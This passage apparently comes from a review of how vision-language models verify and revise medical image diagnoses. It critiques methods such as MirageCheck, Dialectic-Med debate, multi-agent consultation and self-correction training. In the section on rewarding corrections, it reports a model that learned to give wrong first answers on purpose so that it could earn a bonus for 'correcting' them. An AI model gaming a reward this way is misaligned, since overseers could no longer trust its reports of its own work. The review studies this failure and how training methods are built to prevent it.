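MirageCheck lowered false acceptance by 14.6 points compared with self-grounded verification, the strongest of the other methods. The paper's results for individual datasets imply a larger drop of 19.4 points, from 58.9% to 39.5%. The two sets of averages should agree, and Jin and colleagues don't explain why they differ.

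However, MirageCheck also rejects about a third of the correct answers, nearly twice as many as the plain check. If a model answers 41 of 100 questions correctly, then at these average rates the plain check would accept 33 correct and 42 wrong answers, and MirageCheck would accept about 26 of each. About half of the answers MirageCheck accepts would be right, up from 44% with the plain check, but that is still too low to rely on for a diagnosis. MirageCheck also needs about nine model calls per question.

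MirageCheck works better than revoking the same number of acceptances at random. In Jin and colleagues' test on PMC-VQA, MirageCheck raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 64.2%, while random revocation lowered it to 55.3%. Revoking an acceptance whenever a single fresh answer disagreed gave 58.2%. A harder comparison would have been to revoke the acceptances in which the model had stated the least confidence, and the researchers had already collected the confidence statements this would require.

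It is also unclear what caused some of MirageCheck's revocations. Jin and colleagues describe the rival as the model's fresh answer, but when the original answer is wrong, the fresh answer usually repeats the error, so there is nothing to contrast. Yet MirageCheck removed more than a third of the plain check's false acceptances. Some of these revocations may have come from cases where the two answers matched, in which the observation can't have settled a disagreement.

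### Using the verdict to improve the answer

Some systems use self-verification to improve answers over several rounds. Jin and colleagues built such a loop with five rounds. After each check, the model received its previous answer, the verdict and the explanation, and was asked to look at the image again and provide "a corrected answer".

With the plain check, 66.9–96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up both wrong and accepted. Only 1.5–5.9% ended up correct. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the loop changed more answers from correct to wrong than from wrong to correct. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it included a request for a correction even when the model had judged the answer correct.

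Using MirageCheck in the loop prevented the loss but didn't improve accuracy, which ended at 41.3%, almost exactly where it had started. Nearly a third of the method's average advantage over the plain check came from one of the 30 model-dataset combinations, Qwen3-VL on VQA-RAD, where final accuracy was 59.5% with MirageCheck and 34.0% with the plain check.

The researchers also measured how often a model accepted a wrong answer at least once in the five rounds, among questions it had initially got wrong. MirageCheck lowered this rate from 87.7% to 42.7%, though the rate rose for MedGemma on three of the five datasets. A method that rejected every answer would score zero on this measure, so the accuracy figures are a better guide to whether the loop is useful.

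### What a repeated error shows

When a model gives the same wrong answer twice and then approves it, it may be misreading the image in the same way each time. Or it may be able to read the image but favour a hypothesis over what the image shows. Only the second case is confirmation bias as defined in the first section.

Much of the evidence fits the explanation that a model misreads the image the same way when it answers and when it checks. Models repeat their errors even when they can't see their earlier answer, and they accept their own errors more often than those of other models, which presumably misread images differently. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), a study of visual illusions and anomalies, also traces most errors to an initial misreading of the image rather than to faulty logic. But it describes some models that extracted the right information, then doubted it and went back to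 what they knew about such objects. A model that does this every time would also repeat its errors, even though it first read the image correctly.

A stable answer may not depend on the image. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) classifies a medical model's answer as "dangerous" if it stays the same both when the question is reworded and when the image is removed. A model that gave only such answers would look perfectly consistent.

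Models also tend to agree with whatever answer they are asked to check. In 255 cases where Phi-4 had two different answers to the same question, Jin and colleagues had it judge each answer separately. It accepted both in 73% of cases. Where the two answers were "yes" and "no", it accepted both in 63 of 68. Misperception doesn't explain this, because a model that misread the image would still have grounds to reject one of the two. Attachment to a single hypothesis doesn't explain it either. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar mixture of problems in models that grade other models' responses. These models misread images and also rely on cues in the response, so a fluent description with the wrong colour or count can get a high score.

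One test of MirageCheck comes closer to measuring confirmation bias. When Jin and colleagues let the model see the two competing answers during the Measure step, false acceptance rose by 3.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.6–5.6). Seeing the answers seems to have made the model's observations slightly worse. The effect might be larger if the model saw only the answer it favoured, as it does when it reasons about its own first guess.

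Models can judge a statement wrongly even when they have the evidence they need. In another experiment, five models judged statements that placed a region of a scan in the left, right, upper, or lower half of the image. When the prompt included the exact coordinate needed to decide, only 60.4% of their readable verdicts were correct, compared with 54.8% without it. The researchers had written the statements, so the models weren't judging their own guesses, and with the coordinate they didn't need to read the image. Some false acceptances must therefore come from a failure to connect the evidence with the answer.

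The preliminary probe gives a rough idea of how many false acceptances involve a feature that the model can read when asked neutrally. It caught about a quarter of the false acceptances, but it also overturned some correct acceptances, so some of the catches were probably luck. It could test an acceptance only if the model's fresh answer differed from the accepted one, which leaves out most of the repeated errors. To classify those, researchers would have to supply the rival answer themselves, such as atelectasis in the pneumonia case, and then test in a new session whether the model can read the deciding feature.

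## Making the model argue against its diagnosis

A model can approve a wrong diagnosis without comparing it with a serious alternative. Several research groups have tried to force that comparison by making a model look for evidence against its first answer. MirageCheck does this on a small scale by turning two rival answers into a neutral question about the image. Other systems run a full argument, often between copies of one model with different instructions.

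### From falsification to "consider the opposite"

The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists should try to refute their theories instead of collecting support for them. A single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans could prove. On this view, scientists have reason to trust a theory when it has passed tests that could have refuted it.

Lu and Su apply Popper's idea of falsification to diagnosis. They argue that in an ordinary chain of thought, a model looks for evidence to support its previous step, so early errors go unchallenged. They built Dialectic-Med to challenge them. The analogy with Popper is loose because one finding rarely refutes a diagnosis outright. It is more realistic to look for findings whose likelihood ratios count strongly against the diagnosis.

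Psychologists have tested a similar technique on people. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports one experiment on how people judge new evidence about social issues and another on how they test an impression of someone's personality. The researchers led some participants to consider the opposite possibility, either by telling them to or by using materials that made it more noticeable. In both experiments, this reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. That makes sense if the bias is unwitting, as Nickerson describes it, since people who already think they are being fair have no reason to change what they do.

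Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the inevitable anchoring effect*, applied the technique to anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just considered. Listing reasons why the number was inappropriate weakened the effect. They argue that an anchor makes people think of facts that fit it, and that listing reasons against it makes them think of facts that don't.

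A VLM can list reasons against pneumonia as easily as reasons for it, but it can do so without using the image. The reasons have to be true of this particular X-ray, so Dialectic-Med ties them to parts of the image.

### How Dialectic-Med stages an argument

The system has three roles, which a single underlying model can fill:

1. The **proponent** considers the image as a whole and gives an initial hypothesis.
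2. The **opponent**, which has instructions only to refute the hypothesis, writes a "counterfactual probe", a description of something that would count against it. For pneumonia, the probe might ask for signs of lost lung volume.
3. A separate medical encoder for images and text compares the probe with each patch of the image. The result is an attention map.
4. The opponent takes the patches with the highest weights and writes a counter-argument about them.
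5. The **mediator** judges the counter-argument and gives feedback, and the proponent defends or revises its hypothesis.
6. The opponent attacks again, for up to three turns.

In step 3, the encoder turns the probe into a list of numbers $q$ and each patch into a list $v_i$, both of length $d$. Their similarity $s_i$ determines the patch's weight $\alpha_i$:

$$s_i=\frac{q^{\top}v_i}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert v_i\rVert\sqrt d},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

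The weights sum to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply they concentrate on the best match. The "attack strength" is the average weight of the top $k$ patches, and the argument ends if this average falls below 0.3.

In the pneumonia example, the map peaks on the left hemidiaphragm, with a weight above 0.8. The opponent cites the hemidiaphragm's elevation as evidence against pneumonia, and the mediator agrees. The proponent then changes the diagnosis to atelectasis and drops its claim of "patchy consolidations".

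Dialectic-Med records the argument as a path. The link from a hypothesis to the counter-evidence has the attack strength as its weight, and the link from the counter-evidence to the revised hypothesis has the proponent's confidence in the revision. A path's score is the geometric mean of its $n$ weights:

$$\Phi=\left(\prod_{j=1}^{n}w_j\right)^{1/n}.$$

With an attack strength of 0.4 and a confidence of 0.9, the score is $\sqrt{0.4\times0.9}=0.6$. If a second revision adds weights of 0.5 and 0.8, the product falls to 0.144, but its fourth root is about 0.62. The geometric mean therefore keeps a long argument from scoring lower just because it is long.

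The system is supposed to choose the final hypothesis with the highest score. But in Lu and Su's printed algorithm, each accepted revision replaces the current hypothesis and becomes the target of the next attack. This produces a single chain of hypotheses, and the last one is chosen whatever its score. The algorithm also discards any revision that closely resembles an earlier hypothesis, so a proponent that gives up a correct diagnosis can't return to it. The actual software may work differently.

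### Accuracy, invented findings and cost

Lu and Su compared Dialectic-Med with ordinary chain of thought on three medical VQA datasets. The gains were largest on MIMIC-CXR-VQA, a set of questions about chest X-rays:

| MIMIC-CXR-VQA | Chain of thought | Dialectic-Med | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.10% | 76.28% | $6.00 → $22.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.42% | 74.80% | $4.40 → $16.00 |
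| GPT-4o | 65.03% | 72.46% | $4.00 → $15.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.81% | 69.85% | $6.48 → $22.68 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.21% | 61.15% | $0.05 → $0.15 |

GPT-5.1 gained only 4.05 points on VQA-RAD, another radiology dataset, and 3.40 on PathVQA, a pathology dataset. The researchers had filtered MIMIC-CXR-VQA for cases with several competing diagnoses, the kind the system is meant for.

With GPT-4o, the share of sentences containing an invented finding fell from 18.4% to 10.7%, and the share of mentioned findings that were invented fell from 12.1% to 6.5%. Three radiologists rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for how faithful they were to the images, giving Dialectic-Med an average of 4.33 and GPT-4o's chain of thought 3.42. The radiologists didn't know which system had produced each explanation, but a record of a debate may be easy to distinguish from an ordinary chain of thought.

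The system costs three to four times as much as a single chain of thought. The comparison doesn't include the obvious alternative of spending the same money on several independent chains and taking the majority answer.

### An opponent that argues from text alone

Lu and Su also removed parts of the system, using GPT-4o:

| Version | Accuracy on MIMIC-CXR-VQA | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 72.46% | |
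| Encoder without its special training | 69.85% | −2.61 |
| Last turn's answer, no path score | 68.95% | −3.51 |
| No opponent | 67.02% | −5.44 |
| No counterfactual probe | 65.58% | −6.88 |
| No mediator | 64.35% | −8.11 |
| Opponent argues from text alone | 63.15% | −9.31 |
| Single agent, chain of thought | 60.50% | −11.96 |

Using an opponent without the attention map gave worse results than using no opponent. Lu and Su attribute this to the opponent inventing plausible rebuttals. The result fits the finding by Ma and colleagues about statements placed just before the answer, since the proponent also receives the opponent's argument late in the reasoning.

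The last row is hard to reconcile with the main results, where GPT-4o's chain of thought scored 65.03%. The gap is larger on VQA-RAD (74.28% and 66.50%). The discrepancy matters because text-only debate beats a single agent if the right baseline is 60.50%, but does worse if it is 65.03%.

A test of the attack threshold supports the higher baseline. The researchers note that at a threshold of 0.6, so few attacks succeed that the system behaves much like a single chain of thought. At that setting it scored 66.10%, and 11.5% of the findings it mentioned were invented, both close to the main table's figures for GPT-4o. The full system's gain is therefore probably closer to 7 points than 12.

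Removing the attention map also removes a second image encoder trained on radiology images, so some of the 9.31 points may come from that encoder's information rather than from arguing. The version without the counterfactual probe apparently kept the encoder and still lost accuracy, which suggests that searching for contrary evidence also matters. The smaller losses are less certain because the full system's accuracy has a reported margin of ±2.53 points.

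### What attack strength measures

The weights in an attention map must sum to 1, so some patch always gets the most weight, even if nothing in the image matches the probe. Suppose an image has four patches whose similarities, divided by the temperature, are 5, 3, 3 and 3. The best patch gets a weight of 0.71. If the four values drop to 2, 0, 0 and 0, every patch matches the probe less well, but the best patch's weight stays the same. Attack strength therefore measures how much one part of the image stands out from the rest, not how well that part supports the objection.

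The measure also penalises evidence that covers a large area. One of the paper's example probes is "clear lung fields". If 50 patches matched it equally well and shared all the weight, each would get 0.02, and the attack would fail even though the evidence was plain.

The average of $k$ weights that sum to at most 1 can't exceed $1/k$. With four patches, the highest possible attack strength is 0.25, so no attack could reach the threshold of 0.3. The paper doesn't give $k$, but the system must either average at most three patches or calculate attack strength in some other way.

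A real feature can also be poor evidence against the diagnosis. The opponent's prompt gives a sharp costophrenic angle as an example of a finding that contradicts pneumonia. This angle is the corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs, and fluid around the lung makes it look blunt. But pneumonia often occurs without such fluid, so the angle stays sharp. An opponent that follows this example could use accurate observations to argue against many correct diagnoses of pneumonia.

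### Correct diagnoses under attack

A net gain in accuracy doesn't show how often the system abandoned a correct diagnosis. GPT-4o's gain of about 7 questions in 100 could come from correcting 7 wrong answers and abandoning no correct ones, or from correcting 20 and abandoning 13. Lu and Su don't report these counts.

In their threshold test, accuracy stayed between 71.85% and 72.46% for thresholds from 0.2 to 0.4 but fell to 68.40% at 0.1. They attribute the fall to the rejection of too many correct hypotheses. The share of invented findings was 6.8% at 0.1, compared with 6.5% at the default, so invented findings can't account for much of the lost accuracy.

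Even with the default threshold, the system often attacked correct diagnoses. The arguments lasted 2.6 turns on average, with a limit of three, so at most 20% ended after one turn, and the first attack passed the threshold in at least 80% of cases. If the proponent's first diagnosis was correct 65% of the time, as GPT-4o's chain of thought was, the system attacked a correct first diagnosis in at least 45% of cases. The attack score did little to prevent these attacks, although the high final accuracy suggests that the proponent successfully defended many of the correct diagnoses.

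Some models would give in when challenged. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, researchers falsely told a VLM that three specialists had agreed on a different answer. The model abandoned its answer on 94.4% of items with the real image and 98.1% with a blank one. When the researchers only asked whether it was sure and told it to reconsider, it changed 62.5% of its answers with the real image. A second model, from another company, gave in to the false consensus on only 34.2% of items with real images. A proponent like the first model would probably abandon correct diagnoses far more often than one like the second.

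*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports how often a debating panel was correct on text tasks when its label differed from a reference model's. The panel was correct in 54.3%, 50.2% and 29.6% of these cases on three datasets. Some of these disagreements may come from the choice of reference model and not from the debate. No comparable count is available for Dialectic-Med.

A stricter test of Dialectic-Med would count corrected and abandoned diagnoses separately. It would also have the opponent argue from random patches instead of the highlighted ones. If accuracy stayed the same, the visual evidence would not be responsible for the gain.

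### Other ways to bring in contrary evidence

*Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoEV, which tests a finding by blacking out the part of the image it refers to and running the model again. If the model still reports the finding, it probably didn't base the finding on that region. Across four models and two datasets, CoEV raised medical VQA accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average. Lingshu-7B's accuracy on VQA-RAD, for example, rose from 78.1% to 91.2%.

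It is doubtful that the masking produced this gain. According to the paper's equations, CoEV changes any answer it judges factually wrong, regardless of the masking result. The paper doesn't explain how it judges this without the correct answer. One of the paper's examples uses the categories differently, so the equations may contain a mistake. In a separate test of detecting false claims, the factual judgment alone gave an F1 score of 0.599, and adding the masking test raised it only to 0.611. CoEV also starts from findings the model has reported, so it could expose the "patchy consolidations" but would not check for the raised hemidiaphragm.

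Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Before Agreeing*, require debating models to show their evidence. In their EAGLE system, three different VLMs answer a question about an everyday image, draw boxes around the evidence and state what the boxes show. If both the answers and the evidence match, the process stops. Otherwise, each model sees the others' boxes and may revise. In one case, a model that had mistaken a white chair for a backpack corrected the backpack's colour to grey after receiving the other models' boxes.

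EAGLE averaged 72.69% on six benchmarks, compared with 69.64% for a text debate between the same three models and 66.28% for the best single model. Removing the boxes from EAGLE lowered accuracy by 3.25 points on four of the benchmarks, consistent with the result for Dialectic-Med's text-only opponent. More than one round of revision also lowered accuracy. When the best single model criticised and refined its own answers, its average fell to 30.85%, a drop so large that formatting problems may be partly responsible.

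In a pilot study for EAGLE, when all three models gave the same answer, they were right 86.0% of the time if their boxes matched and 77.6% if the boxes didn't. These figures come from only 107 and 85 cases, respectively, so the difference could be due to chance. Matching boxes also wouldn't help in the pneumonia example if all three models boxed the same haze and misread it the same way.

*Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan et al., 2025) adds a permanent dissenter, the Catfish Agent, to a panel of medical agents. It challenges the others more forcefully when they agree too quickly, and has more freedom in difficult cases. On three medical VQA datasets, the panel scored 34%, 58% and 50%, compared with 24%, 32% and 42% for GPT-4o alone. Each dataset had only 50 questions, so the panel beat the best earlier panel by three, two and one questions, respectively.

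The dissenter is meant to prevent "silent agreement", in which agents settle on an answer without discussing it. On difficult text questions from the MedQA exam set, it reduced silent agreement to 17% of cases, from 61–64% in two earlier panels. But silent agreement may not cause most of the errors it accompanies. In one of the earlier panels, agents agreed silently on 64.0% of all questions and 61.9% of those they got wrong. In the other, the figures were 61.0% and 68.1%.

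Some systems make several attempts instead of using a dedicated opponent. *MedMMV* (2025) generates several chains of thought, revises each one up to three times and selects among them. This raised GPT-5's accuracy on a set of difficult medical image questions from 67.9% to 73.6%. In Lu and Su's comparison, MedMMV scored 73.20% on MIMIC-CXR-VQA, slightly above Dialectic-Med with GPT-4o, but they don't say which model MedMMV used. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) tests debate on 13 datasets and finds that it often helps with reasoning and image tasks but is unreliable. Some agents won't change their answers, and others reinforce each other's errors.

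### Agents that conform to one another

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined how such errors spread through six panels of medical AI agents. They used a language model to label failures in 14,400 cases, half of them with images. In one pathology case, an agent chose the right answer but described the specimen label as a surgical clamp. The other agents built on that description, and the panel unanimously chose the wrong answer. In 41–48% of cases from the three image datasets, the final decision relied on an agent's assigned specialty instead of the evidence.

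Agents repeated their initial views in 98.4% of cases, but that isn't necessarily a failure, because an agent with a correct view should keep it. The panel's final decision suppressed a correct minority view in 5.1% of cases. These rates may be too high, since medical experts rejected 48 of 200 failures that the language model flagged.

Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, measured conformity more directly, using text-only medical questions. Three agents answered independently, read a summary of one another's analyses and answered again. On MedQA, the results were:

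| | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, before → after | 81.2% → 96.8% | 90.3% → 96.1% | 55.8% → 83.7% |
| Accuracy when unanimous, before → after | 89.9% → 84.5% | 94.0% → 92.0% | 79.9% → 70.9% |
| Lone correct agent joined the majority | 71.9% | 61.6% | 59.1% |
| Lone wrong agent joined the majority | 76.4% | 68.4% | 77.7% |

The last two rows cover questions where two agents agreed and one disagreed. With Qwen3-32B, the dissenting agent was almost as likely to give up a correct answer as a wrong one. Consultation therefore produced agreement but did little to separate correct answers from wrong ones. A simulation showed that agreement would have remained a useful sign of accuracy if agents had switched only when they were wrong.

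Consultation was also 0.9–4.4 points less accurate than a majority vote over five independent answers from the same model, although it needed nine model calls instead of five. The comparison for Dialectic-Med did not include such a vote. The agents in this study had no image and were not told to refute one another, so a good visual opponent might do better.

One dissenter may not be enough to change a panel's answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often language models adopted a wrong answer from seven peers. When no peer took the model's side, models of up to 4 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer 27.8% of the time. The rate was 29.2% with one ally and fell to 3.5% only with four. Models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed much less, and each added ally reduced the rate further, from 7.1% with none to 0.3% with four.

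Telling agents that being right matters doesn't solve the problem either. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) promised debating models a reward for correct answers, but they abandoned correct answers about as often as they did without the promise, and in many cases more often. Lord and colleagues similarly found that asking people to be fair did less than giving them a specific procedure.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest having the agents vote before they interact and consult only if they disagree. This kept accuracy within 0.4 points of the full procedure and reduced the average number of model calls from nine to between 4.5 and 7.0. But it leaves unanimous errors unchallenged, and on 5–19% of questions all three agents began with the same wrong answer. Using three different models reduced initial unanimity on a Vietnamese exam set from 72.3% to 39.6%, so more questions would lead to a consultation.

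## Training models to revise their answers

Debates and counter-evidence checks leave the model unchanged and require extra computation for every question. Training could instead teach a model to revise wrong answers by itself. A good test of such training would use the model's own errors, count the right answers it abandons, and include kinds of images that were not in the training data, but few studies do all three.

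### Why ordinary training may discourage revision

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example responses. In *ReCoT*, Qu, Hu and colleagues (2025) blame this stage for confirmation bias in smaller VLMs. The examples are mostly positive and favor coherent dialogue, so the model rarely sees a wrong answer followed by a correction. This explanation is plausible, but it is hard to confirm by adding corrections to the training data, because that could make a model revise more often even if the bias had another cause.

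Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows, which is a problem if the model rarely corrects its own mistakes. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) added "Wait" to the responses of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The model changed a wrong answer to a right one in 0.3% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 0.2%. When they used a prompt to encourage self-correction during training, useful corrections still made up less than 1% of the attempts.

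Reinforcement learning can make a model stop revising its answers. In *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Yin and Durrett (2026) fine-tuned two models on examples of correcting a route through a maze. After ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the final route, both models submitted their first route every time.

### ReCoT: practice with wrong first answers

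ReCoT begins with supervised fine-tuning on conversations in which the first answer may be wrong. In one example, the question is what a boy is doing with a cat. The correct answer is "feeding it", but the researchers replace it with "grooming it". The model learns to continue by explaining that the cat is eating from a bowl the boy is holding, and then to give the correct answer.

In a second format, the researchers change the first answer but keep the original reasoning. That reasoning doesn't contain the wrong answer, so the model learns to solve the problem again instead of finding the mistake.

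The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same input $x$, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. It compares the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

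The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\ln 2\approx0.693$. If training makes the preferred response twice as probable and the rejected response half as probable, the loss falls to about 0.626 with $\beta=0.1$. A larger $\beta$ makes the loss level off sooner, which keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

Qu and colleagues use pairs of reflections, one preferred and one rejected, to try to make the reflection agree with the final answer. In their printed example, the question is what a dress, a tissue and a grapefruit have in common. The preferred reflection checks each proposed property in turn, while the rejected one only states that all three are soft. Both favour "soft", so a pair like this may teach the model to write more rather than to be more consistent.

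*ReCoT* measures consistency by having GPT-4o judge whether the reflection assesses the initial answer correctly and supports the final one. It also reports two correction scores, CSRself and CSRctrl. Judging by their names, CSRself probably covers the model's own wrong answers and CSRctrl covers wrong answers that the researchers inserted. The table gives results for two sizes of the Mulberry model on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images.

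| | Ordinary fine-tuning, no reflection | Ordinary fine-tuning, with reflection | ReCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2B | 39.81% | 38.76% | 40.33% |
| Accuracy, 7B | 46.86% | 46.86% | 45.33% |
| CSRself, 2B | – | 2.05 | 18.68 |
| CSRself, 7B | – | 2.87 | 18.29 |
| CSRctrl, 2B | – | 6.97 | 39.36 |
| CSRctrl, 7B | – | 14.36 | 45.97 |

Both models corrected far more answers after ReCoT, but accuracy rose by only half a point for the smaller one and fell by 1.5 points for the larger one. Changes from correct answers to wrong ones probably explain much of this. The 7B model made such changes at a rate of 9.90% on MMMU. If that is a share of all questions, and CSRself is the share of wrong first answers that the model corrected, the losses and corrections almost exactly cancel. The rate of lost answers was lower on easier benchmarks, at 6.00% on MMStar and 2.18% on ScienceQA.

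If the two scores measure what their names suggest, models corrected inserted errors more than twice as often as their own. A model often would not have made the inserted error itself, so it can find the right answer by answering the question again.

In another test, the 2B model's rationale agreed with the original answer 98.9% of the time when that answer was correct and 1.13% of the time when it was incorrect. Such accurate judgment of its own answers would be hard to reconcile with the small change in its accuracy on MMMU, so probably either the incorrect answers in this test were inserted rather than generated by the model, or the questions were easier.

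### Sherlock: correcting the rest of a response

*Sherlock* (Ding and Zhang, 2025) first tested how well two existing models, LLaVA-CoT and VL-Rethinker, correct themselves. LLaVA-CoT had learned to reason from examples, and VL-Rethinker had learned through reinforcement learning. A text-only model introduced an error into one influential step in the first half of each chain of thought, and the VLM continued from there. Accuracy fell to around 25%, about the level of guessing.

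On the 1,000 questions of MathVista, a mathematics benchmark, words such as "wait", "however" or "check" followed the error in 104 of LLaVA-CoT's traces and 94 of VL-Rethinker's. The final answer was right in 27.9% of those LLaVA-CoT traces and 63.8% of those VL-Rethinker traces. Searching for such words misses recoveries that happen without them, which were common in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, but with accuracy this low there could be few. Asking the models to revise a complete response didn't help either, even when another model supplied a critique.

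Sherlock's training has three stages:

1. **Fine-tuning.** The model learns to write a good response from scratch and also to write it after being shown a weaker one. The good responses come from an existing dataset, and the weaker ones come from a version of the model with less training.
2. **Preference training with reference answers.** The researchers cut a good response at a random step and have the model finish it from a noisy version of the image. The model then learns to prefer the original ending. The shared beginning doesn't count, so it isn't penalised for steps that were already correct.
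3. **Preference training without reference answers.** The model answers new questions and revises each answer three times. If all three revisions give the same answer, the last one becomes the preferred response. The rejected response is the first attempt with an ending generated from a noisy image.

An early cut or a noisier image usually produces a worse ending, so Ding and Zhang adjust $\beta$ for each pair. For a cut at step $i$ of $n$ and noise level $\epsilon$, they use

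$$\beta=\frac{1}{4\left(0.5+(i/n)^{0.5+\epsilon/2}\right)}.$$

For a cut at the last step, $\beta$ is $1/6$ at any noise level. As the cut moves toward the start of a long response, $\beta$ approaches $1/2$, which makes training more cautious where the two responses differ most.

In the third stage, three revisions may agree because the answer is correct or because the model keeps repeating the same mistake. Jin and colleagues found that medical models usually repeated their errors even when they couldn't see their earlier answers. On such questions, the agreement test would select wrong answers as the preferred ones.

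The final model still improved on average across eight benchmarks:

| Average score | First answer | After three revisions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 63.2 | 63.0 |
| Mulberry | 63.9 | 63.8 |
| Sherlock after stage 1 | 62.2 | 63.0 |
| Sherlock after stage 2 | 63.2 | 64.4 |
| Sherlock after stage 3 | 64.1 | 65.4 |

Here the model revises its own answers, so the test is more relevant than one with inserted errors. But revising gained only 1.3 points, compared with 1.0 for taking the majority of eight independent answers, though it took half as long. The averages don't show how many right answers the model gave up, and Ding and Zhang didn't hold one kind of image out of training to test whether the habit of revising transfers.

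A separate verifier stopped the revisions once it judged an answer correct. On MathVista, this raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.9% and cut computing time by about a third, which suggests that part of the difficulty is deciding when to stop revising.

The training also improves a model's first answer, before any revision, as the first column shows. *Self-Correction is More than Refinement* (2024) makes this the main goal. It sorts a model's own corrections into preferred and rejected responses and trains the model to answer well the first time.

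### Rewarding the correction without rewarding the mistake

When a model corrects its own wrong answer, ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the whole response, so it reinforces the mistake along with the correction. Giving a bonus for corrections can make this worse. Ding and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for changing a wrong answer to a right one, 0.75 for keeping a right answer, 0 for staying wrong and −0.25 for abandoning a right answer. After about 200 training steps, the model began giving a wrong first answer despite correct reasoning, then "correcting" it.

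Their solution, Octopus, starts by making corrections less rare. The model produces eight responses to a question, each with a first attempt, a special marker and a second attempt. Octopus pairs every first attempt with every second attempt, which gives 64 combinations, and selects a balanced set of good and bad ones. If at least one first attempt is wrong and at least one second attempt is right, Octopus can combine them into an example of a successful correction.

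Octopus then trains the model in two phases. The first phase excludes the first attempt from the reward-based update and keeps the model's first attempts close to what they were before, so the model can't earn the bonus by learning to make mistakes. In the second phase, the first attempt counts only if both attempts are right or both are wrong.

Octopus can pair a second attempt with a first attempt that it didn't originally follow, so the second attempt has to make sense without the first. Octopus therefore teaches the model to do something close to starting again. This may be an advantage, because Fan and colleagues found that models corrected more of their errors when the old reasoning was removed.

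Octopus raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on seven benchmarks from 62.2% to 71.7%. The best ordinary reinforcement learning method reached 70.7%, so most of that gain doesn't depend on learning to revise. Pairing attempts at random instead of selecting useful corrections gave 68.6%, so the selection matters. On MMStar, the second attempts were more accurate than the first, but Ding and colleagues don't report how many right answers the model changed to wrong ones. The benchmarks include charts, diagrams and photographs, but none tests a type of image deliberately excluded from training.

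Tang and colleagues did run such a test. Their method, VRRL, trains a model that receives visual feedback after each attempt. In one task, the model gives the coordinates of an item in a table. The system marks that point with a red dot and returns a close-up, and the model either moves the point or accepts it. In the other task, the system draws the route the model proposes on a maze.

VRRL uses random turn masking to reduce the credit that early mistakes receive. In a sequence of $T$ turns, it picks a starting turn $k$ at random and updates the model only on turns $k$ to $T$. The earlier turns stay in the input, so the model practises continuing from any mistakes they contain. Turn $t$ is included whenever $k\le t$, which has probability $t/T$. In a four-turn sequence, the first turn therefore counts a quarter of the time and the last always counts. An early mistake in a successful sequence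 still gets some credit, but much less than the final correction.

As the model improves, it makes fewer mistakes to learn from. VRRL therefore saves sequences that ended in a wrong answer, removes the final step in which the model accepted that answer, and has the model continue from there. Because these errors are the model's own, correcting them is closer to real use than correcting errors that researchers wrote. VRRL also gives partial credit when an attempt gets closer to the target.

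The models trained on small tables with questions about row and column headers. Tang and colleagues then tested them on other material:

| Accuracy | 3B: ordinary reinforcement learning | 3B: VRRL | 7B: ordinary reinforcement learning | 7B: VRRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger tables | 78.6% | 88.6% | 91.4% | 89.6% |
| Cells inside a table | 13.5% | 20.3% | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| Bar charts | 30.7% | 33.5% | 46.8% | 57.0% |
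| Scatter plots | 37.2% | 40.3% | 86.0% | 89.7% |

Both columns for each size start from a model that had already learned from examples to revise its answers. Accuracy rose more in mazes larger than those used in training, from 26.0% to 39.2% for one model and from 36.0% to 52.2% for another. Much of the accuracy in those mazes came from revision, which added 13.6 and 23.0 points to the models' first attempts. These are net gains, so revision may also have made some correct routes wrong.

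These results came from combining masking with the saved mistakes and partial credit. On tables and charts, adding only random turn masking lowered the 3B model's average from 40.0% to 37.5%. Adding only the saved mistakes raised it to 42.6%, but the model stopped revising its first attempt. Using both gave 43.4%, and adding partial credit to both gave 45.7%.

The larger obstacle to using VRRL for diagnosis is the lack of visual feedback. A red dot in the wrong cell shows the model where its answer falls in the image, so the model only has to compare the dot with the target. A model that writes "pneumonia" under an X-ray gets no comparable feedback. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't readily apply to open-ended questions about real images.

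### Steering, reminding and retraining compared

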